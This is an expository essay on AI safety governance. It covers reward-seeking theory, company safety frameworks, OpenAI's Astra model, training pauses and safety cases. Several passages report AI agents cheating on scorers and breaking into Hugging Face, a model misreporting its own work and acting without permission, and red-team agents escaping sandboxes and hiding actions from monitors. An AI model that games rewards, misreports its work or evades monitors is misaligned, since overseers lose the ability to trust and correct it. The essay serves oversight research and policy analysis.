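The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about what happened. The investigators had to infer the agents' motives largely from records of their actions and reasoning, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Even a genuine transcript may not show everything that influenced a model. According to beSpacific's copy of the report (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which redacted some of their findings. They said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except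 where they noted otherwise.

### Whether language models seek reward

AIXI chooses every action to maximise its future reward, but a language model need not work that way. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that rewards in training strengthen the behaviour that earned them, without necessarily making the system seek reward. A model rewarded for good code may simply have learned to write good code. After training, it usually receives no more rewards.

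Some of the experiments support Turner. Stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks, whereas an agent that cared only about its score would ignore a request not to cheat unless cheating could lower that score. Anthropic's results also depended on whether the researchers had described cheating as acceptable, even though cheating earned the same reward either way.

The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with the most reassuring reading of Turner's argument. The agents pursued the scorer during an evaluation, when a higher score would not normally change the model. Training may have taught them to pursue whatever judges their work, at least in some situations. Such a habit would be less dangerous than the single-minded pursuit of reward in the 2011 papers, because good instructions can often override it, but a capable system that followed it could still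 hurt people.

Another objection is that almost any misbehaviour can be made to fit the theory afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated a failure, and it describes reward hacking as unanticipated. Ring and Orseau did anticipate the general problem, in an argument published more than a decade before these experiments, but nobody could have used their formula to predict that o3 would cheat in 30% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another.

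The theory is easier to judge when its predictions are separated by what would count against them.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained with rewards will exploit flaws in scoring | Capable models rarely cheat, even when it is easy | Supported, though rates vary enormously |
| An agent that can control its reward will nearly always do so | A model has the opportunity but seldom takes it | Contradicted for one language model, which tampered in 0.14% of trials |
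| An agent will replace the people who reward it | Agents with the opportunity leave those people in place | No clear test |
| Valuing the world instead of the reward removes the incentive to tamper | An agent built this way still tampers | Works in Hibbard's two examples, but has no comparable test in language models |

The second prediction failed only if it applies to language models. Its supporters could say that the model in Denison's experiment did not plan far enough ahead or did not understand what it could gain. Either may be true, but if supporters can always cite a missing condition, the argument is of little use to engineers unless they can measure that condition.

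A milder counterpart to Dewey's prediction appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' ratings might have contributed. Training had apparently favoured answers that pleased people over answers that were good for them.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that such warnings identify features that make a harm more likely in particular conditions, and criticises predictions that assume a technology's nature determines its effects. Under this approach, the useful lesson from the 2011 papers is that a system becomes more likely to cheat if it can influence its score and cheating is easier than honest work. Developers can respond by hiding the scorer or checking results in a second way, without first deciding whether the system "wants" reward.

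The theorists did not foresee that learning to cheat at programming could make a model misbehave elsewhere, or that a sentence telling the model it was allowed to cheat could largely prevent the other misbehavior. The agents they imagined had nothing like the knowledge of human conduct that language models learn from text.

They also mostly analysed one agent at a time, so their results gave little information about hundreds of agents sharing discoveries on a message board. According to an excerpt in the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent that came across the attack on Hugging Face judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, which these analyses would not have led anyone to expect.

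## Artificial intelligence: thresholds, audits, laws and pauses

In 2011, theorists could warn that a capable agent might go after its own reward, but they had no advice for a company whose tests found such an agent. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to plan their responses in advance. A company names a dangerous capability that its models do not yet have, tests each new model for it, and promises specific precautions once a model has it.

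AI companies' safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards for models that reach them, combine policy with exploratory engineering. Naming a capability is a loose form of exploratory engineering, because somebody has to work out what harm a future model could cause and what abilities it would need to cause it. The promise is a policy that the company sets for itself. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early frameworks also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were inadequate.

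An AI company has to choose which capabilities to watch. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all these criteria. The ability to undermine safeguards did not, so OpenAI put it on a separate list for further research. Choosing capabilities in advance has the same weakness as choosing design-basis accidents for reactors, because the choice can leave out what later goes wrong. A month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

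### One threshold from definition to release

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases one. A model at the Critical level could create new ways to cause severe harm, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if, without human help, it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's makers do not know about), including the most severe kinds, in many well-protected critical systems. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

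OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model it was testing, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions and reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. The company took these precautions without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold.

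Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Those flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this benchmark than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

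On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. The evidence that Astra is dangerous is strong, but the first condition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and the tests OpenAI described covered only a few. Whether a few were enough was a matter of judgement. OpenAI leaned towards caution, but a company in more of a hurry could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results.

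OpenAI wrote the definition, organised the tests and decided what the results meant. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates the company's models and reports to its leadership and a committee of its board. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra too, but kept the decision for itself. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role with reactors.

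OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning. The finding delayed parts of the work and led to restricted access to the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI could still release Astra because the framework requires only adequate safeguards, which OpenAI judged it had.

Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that look for misuse and monitors high-risk users across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that such checks could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated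 to security.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but by the rule of thumb that applied to reactors, even 100 tests without an attempt would show only that the true rate was probably below 3%. The tests also cannot show how Astra would behave when faced with a temptation its testers had not thought of.

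### Promises that their author can change

AI companies can change the safety policies they set for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally divided models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable, which implied it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

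Anthropic (2026) had expected its thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but in practice the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

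Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly and that no single company might be able to implement some of the safeguards in its plan alone. It cited a report in which RAND judged that the highest standard of protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was "currently not possible".

The main reason was competition. According to the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

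Whether a pause by a careful company would make the world less safe depends on how much influence the company has. Suppose that it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 3, for a total of about 4. Pausing removes the careful company's point, so the world becomes less safe only if the pause raises the rival's contribution above 4 points, perhaps because the rival had been copying the careful company's safety methods. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The risk from rivals could justify carrying on in some circumstances, but a company that wants to carry on has a strong incentive to believe that it does.

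Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although he accepted that people could easily have thought it binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post answered that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless.

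Williams and Freund found the escape clause in a footnote. The clause's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and applied if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So Karnofsky was right about the text. But if employees kept describing the policy as binding, the critics had good reason to feel misled, since few people would have looked for the exception in a footnote.

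Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They argued that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. They thought it better for a company to be honest about what it would do than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without adding anything in return.

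Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the overall danger from its models and why it is going ahead. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself on them, and it has kept its existing safeguards. But it must submit a Risk Report to outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the public version leaves out a great deal. Anthropic could even conclude in a report that the risk was unacceptably high and still release the model.

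The choice of thresholds changed too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without making them a formal risk category. Six months later, OpenAI put Astra at its highest level because of the model's cyber capabilities. A model could therefore trigger one company's strictest duties without crossing any threshold in another company's policy.

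### What the law adds

Governments have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties. The main laws apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | What a developer must show | To whom | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from internal use, and serious incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
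| The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has had power to enforce on general-purpose models since August 2026 | An assessment of the most serious risks, steps to reduce them, and serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

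The European Union has the strongest powers. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect such a company, though it might care about the publicity.

California's law comes closest to fixing the weakness that Anthropic's revision exposed, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore avoid a fine by openly withdrawing a promise to pause before breaking it.

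Companies can also keep their most demanding promises out of the documents that explain how they comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with California and EU law. Its separate Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical level, includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

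The risk assessments in OpenAI's legal framework mainly cover released models, and they include internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. But several of the failures in 2026 happened during testing or training. Boiler inspectors had a simpler job because a boiler could not hurt anyone until it was heated.

### What stopped work in 2026

A threshold is useful only if a company will act on a bad result. OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, so it is possible to see what led to each pause and how the company decided to resume.

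OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an early case. A few employees had been using a model trained to work on its own for long periods, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and improved its monitoring, then let a limited number of people use the model again.

The larger pauses concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause for the latest models intended for release and a longer one for the largest planned training run. A second round of pauses began in September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the access to 20 September and attributes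 it to a flaw in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | What came before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and early results from Astra | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
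| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's access to the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Attempts by teams of agents to break out, followed by repairs |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Cancelled | OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further |

Much of OpenAI's response was reactive, prompted by accidents. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a model that testing stopped before the public could use it. The Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gives two reasons. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

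OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved worse than its predecessor, not because it had reached a new capability threshold. Only weeks earlier, the company had called that predecessor its most aligned model to date. Good results for one model are therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the two are closely related. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. The decision was therefore a weaker test of the company's willingness to stop than it would have been if the model had been dangerous but otherwise excellent.

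Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

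OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review that found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

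OpenAI also changed how it would stop a run. In August it said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. In November the company described a "control room" that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Under the August time limits, a harmful run could still continue for about an hour before anyone gave that order, so speeding up detection and decisions would now help far more than speeding up the halt itself.

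OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varied widely. It also said that its pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said that no security incident had influenced the decision.

The pauses show that a leading company will give up days or weeks of work for safety, even when no law requires it. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 waited seven months, but they did not have to worry about investors or a rival's next product.

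### Safety cases for training

Three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for continuing such work. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, recommended that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested that AI developers use them to justify both developing and deploying a system.

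A capability threshold marks the point at which a model is considered dangerous. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the work is safe enough to continue, so missing evidence should count against going ahead.

OpenAI's version has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it, and monitors what it does. The training team should fix tasks that a model could complete by cheating. It should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the run must stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to write reasoning that pleased the graders, and people would lose a way of noticing bad intentions.

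Under the confinement rules, the company must continually attack its own systems using partly trained versions of the model. It must also store records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would check the argument. Someone from another team looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI would have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument. After a serious incident, it would publish the results of its investigation.

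The dissent report is a sensible answer to the problem that Ord and colleagues described, since it has someone look for the mistake that would make the rest of the argument worthless. The vetoes are less independent than they appear because all the reviewers work for the company and read a case from the same team, so a fact missing from that case could mislead all of them. Auditors would have enough access to check the case, but OpenAI did not propose to give them a veto.

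OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Reactor engineers can analyse a design that will change little after they build it, but training is meant to change the model, so evidence from a partly trained model has to support a conclusion about one that does not yet exist. Reaching that conclusion requires exploratory engineering, but without anything as dependable as the rocket equation.

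Confinement is the easiest part to argue in advance, because it depends less on how the model will behave. Even a very capable model cannot send data through an unplugged cable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases by then, and that it relied more on confinement early in training, when it knew less about a model's behaviour. Once employees start using a model for practical work, it needs wider access, and the company has to rely more on the model behaving well.

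The September proposal covered only reinforcement learning, not release to employees or the public. In November OpenAI said that a model would need a safety review before moving to each new stage. It said its internal advisory group and board committee "may" review and oversee the resulting decisions, but did not promise that they always would.

### Agreeing on a common pace

Developers that use safety cases still face the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. In late 2026, OpenAI similarly complained that it had to choose precautions without knowing whether other laboratories were taking comparable ones. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

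Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that each company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed an agreed limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too capable for them to understand. The proposal came a few hours after Dario Amodei of Anthropic presented ideas for laws on the pace of frontier development. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce its limits or what role governments would play.

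Any such agreement needs a measurement that all the companies accept. OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one word or part of a word at a time. If the model gave the *N* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

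This measure is convenient because a company can track it throughout training, but it would be much harder to use in an agreement than the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The scores also don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its score. OpenAI published its own models' scores to encourage a common standard, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

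## When each approach works better, and what it costs

Shared limits on AI would need technical work to measure what a model can do, and policy to make companies comply. Most plans combine the two approaches in this way. But a government with limited money and time still has to decide which to rely on and in what order.

### How they compare

Exploratory engineers could study rockets using settled scientific laws, but nobody has such laws for language models. Policymakers can manage with less science, as the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 did, but they have to predict how people will behave, which is where the penicillin law fell short.

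Even experts can fail to foresee how their research will be used. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature. For example, nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that physicists could expect a far more destructive bomb long before anyone built one.

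Analysis is usually faster than policy. A small group can often finish a calculation in weeks, while American agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing their encryption. But a calculation doesn't protect anyone until people act on it, so the whole process may take as long as policy does.

An analyst can't stop people who refuse to listen, but doesn't need to if the analysis shows that the harm is physically impossible. For example, if no bomb can ignite the air, a hostile government's bomb can't either.

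Governments can compel people to obey restrictions on a technology, but Sandberg reviewed a long list of such restrictions and found that none was completely effective. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after Dolly the sheep was born, and the bans have held largely because so few people want it. Bans tend to fail when people badly want a technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but software crossed borders too easily. Research and commercial sales are easier to stop than the technology itself, because most researchers and companies want to stay within the law.

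If an alarm turns out to be false, exploratory engineering has wasted some researchers' time, while a restriction has deprived everyone of the technology's benefits. The restriction may also outlast the original fear because somebody profits from it. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban.

If analysts miss a real danger, their report may be worse than no report, because people relax. Experience can mislead people in the same way. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economics paper, points out that when harms are rare and extreme, people grow more confident that a technology is safe the longer it goes without a disaster. General precautions, such as a reactor's portable pumps, are more useful in these cases because they work even if nobody has identified the danger.

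Elected legislatures, unlike specialists, have a right to restrict what people do. When specialists also work in secret, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did, the people at risk cannot object. But policy is not always democratic. According to The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, people who sincerely worry about a new technology often end up allied with companies that want to keep out competitors. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who reviewed recombinant DNA research showed that outsiders can judge technical evidence if they have time and someone explains it to them.

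### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the stakes. Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Restricting it causes a loss of 20, in whatever unit measures losses, and prevents 60% of the harm if the danger is real. An analysis causes a loss of 1, detects a real danger 70% of the time, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none.

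A government could do nothing, restrict the technology at once, or pay for an analysis and restrict it only if the analysts warn of danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, in which case it would cause a loss of 1,000. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 50. Restricting at once brings a certain loss of 20 and leaves 40% of the expected loss, which is another 20, for a total of 40.

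Analysing first takes a few more steps. The chance of an alarm, true or false, is:

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13

The government therefore expects to pay 0.13 × 20, or 2.6, for restrictions. A danger that the analysts detect still causes 400 of harm, and one that they miss causes the full 1,000. The total expected cost is:

1 + 2.6 + (0.05 × 0.7 × 400) + (0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000) = 32.6

| Loss if the danger is real | Do nothing | Restrict at once | Analyse first |
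|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 32.6 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 220 | 293.6 |

Doing nothing is cheapest for losses below about 170. Analysing first is cheapest from there to about 1,800, and above that the government should restrict at once.

The analysis loses its value at high stakes because the government should restrict the technology whatever the analysts find. If they find nothing, the chance that the danger is real falls from 5% to about 1.7%. With 10,000 at stake, the remaining expected loss is about 172, and a restriction would prevent about 103 of it at a cost of 20.

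Fewer false alarms would hardly help, because even with none, analysing first would lead to a loss of 291.7 at the highest stakes. Waiting for the analysts would become the better choice only if they detected at least about 95% of real dangers. That would be hard for exploratory engineers, who are better at proving a danger than at ruling one out.

The calculation so far assumes that no harm occurs during the analysis. Suppose instead that a fifth of the expected harm would come before the analysts finish, too early for a later restriction to prevent it. With 1,000 at stake, analysing first then costs 36.8 instead of 32.6. A complete pause during the analysis would avoid the extra 4.2, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If a pause is unavoidable and costs more than 7.4, the government would do better to restrict at once. With 10,000 at stake, the early harm adds 42 to the cost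 of analysing first, so a pause is worth ten times as much, but restricting at once is cheaper than analysing first even with a pause.

The example also assumes that analysts only detect dangers, but they may find remedies too. Suppose they find a safer design whenever they detect a real danger, and requiring that design raises the harm prevented from 60% to 90%. At a loss of 10,000, analysing first then costs 188.6, less than the 220 for restricting without analysis. But restricting at once and analysing as well costs only 116. When the possible loss is large, the best reason to pay for exploratory engineering may be to improve a restriction that is already in force.

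### When a warning helps the wrong people

Setting the price of an analysis at 1 leaves out any harm the analysis does. Its findings can be an information hazard, because a convincing account of how a catastrophe could happen may also help someone cause it.

Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, worried that making a bomb was far easier than the public realised. He told the writer John McPhee that one method was so simple he did not want to describe it. McPhee published these remarks, and according to Nielsen they inspired at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. Just learning that an easy method existed was enough to start them looking. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one of these bombs, perhaps because uranium and plutonium are so hard to get.

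Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls this kind of difficulty a "persuasion paradox". Sceptics reasonably want a detailed, believable account of how a disaster could happen before they take a risk seriously, but the people best able to give one have good reason not to. He faced this problem in 2026, when he removed a section on specific viruses from the published version of a talk. All the material was already public, but he saw no good reason to collect it in one place.

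A group of people who know a dangerous fact may struggle to keep it quiet even if they all mean well. Suppose 20 researchers independently decide whether to publish it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse. The remedy is for the researchers to share their reasoning and decide together, as American physicists eventually did in 1940 when they set up a committee to censor papers on fission.

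Secrecy has risks too, because outsiders cannot correct mistakes they cannot see. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) recommends treating openness as a matter of degree. For example, researchers can share sensitive work only with trusted people who accept conditions on its use. Similarly, Google's team proved that it had an attack on Bitcoin's encryption without revealing how the attack worked.

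Researchers can also warn a government privately, as Szilard and Albert Einstein did when they wrote to President Roosevelt about uranium in 1939. But a government may want the weapon for itself, and the 1939 letter helped start the American effort to build the bomb.

How much to publish depends largely on who needs the details. Users of encryption need to know which schemes are vulnerable to replace them, so broad publication usually helps them. A regulator who wants to ban a dangerous germ may need only its general features, and the exact recipe would mostly help an attacker.

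### When safety makes a dangerous technology sell

Safety engineering can also bring a danger closer by making the technology more attractive. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this argument about AI in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). Nielsen thinks much of the work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has made a catastrophe more likely.

He first argues that the main danger is the power a superintelligent system would give to whoever controlled it, or to the system itself. It could help people discover cheap, simple ways to cause enormous destruction. An obedient system controlled by a doomsday cult would be just as dangerous as a disobedient one acting alone. Companies can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but armies will want versions without these limits, and other people can undo this training. Researchers working with the biologist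 Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars making an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic germ.

Alignment makes AI a better product. Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The safety researcher Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s. The technique made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success set off a very expensive race to build more powerful systems.

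Total risk depends on both how many systems people use and how risky each one is. If a safety method halves the risk from each system but makes the systems so appealing that companies deploy three times as many, the total risk rises by half.

Supporters of alignment can reply that the race might have happened anyway. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay, which quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen himself says this failure gave other companies a strong reason to make their chatbots behave well. If companies would soon have developed a similar method without Christiano's work, then his work sped up the race only a little, and by the same reasoning added only a little safety.

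A stronger reply is that powerful AI may arrive whether or not anyone has learned to control it. Sandberg expects disastrous consequences if it arrives before there is a way to make it safe. Nielsen agrees that people should not want uncontrolled superintelligence, but he objects to treating control as the whole problem. The Roots of Progress is more optimistic. It treats safety as one of the achievements of progress and compares designing safe AI to inventing the seat belt. The comparison does not answer Nielsen's worry about misuse, because a seat belt does not make a car more useful to someone who wants to run people over.

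Nielsen's argument applies best to methods that make a system more pleasant or obedient, since customers will pay for those. It applies less well to tests that can keep a product off the market, such as the ones that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. He suggests researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. Independent testers may find this useful question hard to answer, because their approval also helps companies sell their products.

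### What restrictions cost

Policy has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the people a delayed technology would have helped. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, and Andrea O'Sullivan made this case in Communications of the ACM in 2018. They argued for "permissionless innovation", which lets people try new things by default and has regulators step in mostly after something goes wrong.

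Thierer and O'Sullivan say that the Food and Drug Administration's slow approval in the 1980s of misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, led to up to 15,000 deaths. They also discuss driverless cars. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and they cite an estimate that driverless cars could cut such deaths by up to 90%. In a model they cite, a 5% regulatory delay to these cars causes 15,500 additional deaths, and a 25% delay causes 112,400.

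The driverless-car figures are less certain than they look. The 90% was a forecast about cars the public could not yet buy, so Thierer and O'Sullivan rejected speculation about harms while relying on speculation about benefits. Their general point still holds, because a fair comparison has to count both harms and benefits. In the worked example, the 20 units for a restriction should include the losses to everyone who would have benefited from the technology.

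Their preferred policy also depends on being able to repair the damage afterwards. Courts can compensate the victims of a faulty product, and its maker can fix the next version, but neither helps much after a pandemic. Thierer and O'Sullivan accept that a few uses of AI, including any that threaten human existence, may need stricter control. So their argument is mainly about the low-stakes cases, where doing nothing is also the better choice in the worked example.

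Regulators can be cautious while giving up fewer of a technology's benefits if they restrict particular steps instead of whole fields. Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues proposed this for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. A gene drive might wipe out a mosquito-borne disease, but it might also damage an entire ecosystem. The Hastings Center's *“Off Ramps Rather than Barricades” in Governance of Emerging Technologies* describes their proposal to let research continue through a series of checkpoints where people could still turn back. This works only while the organisms are in the laboratory, since nobody may be able to recall them after release.

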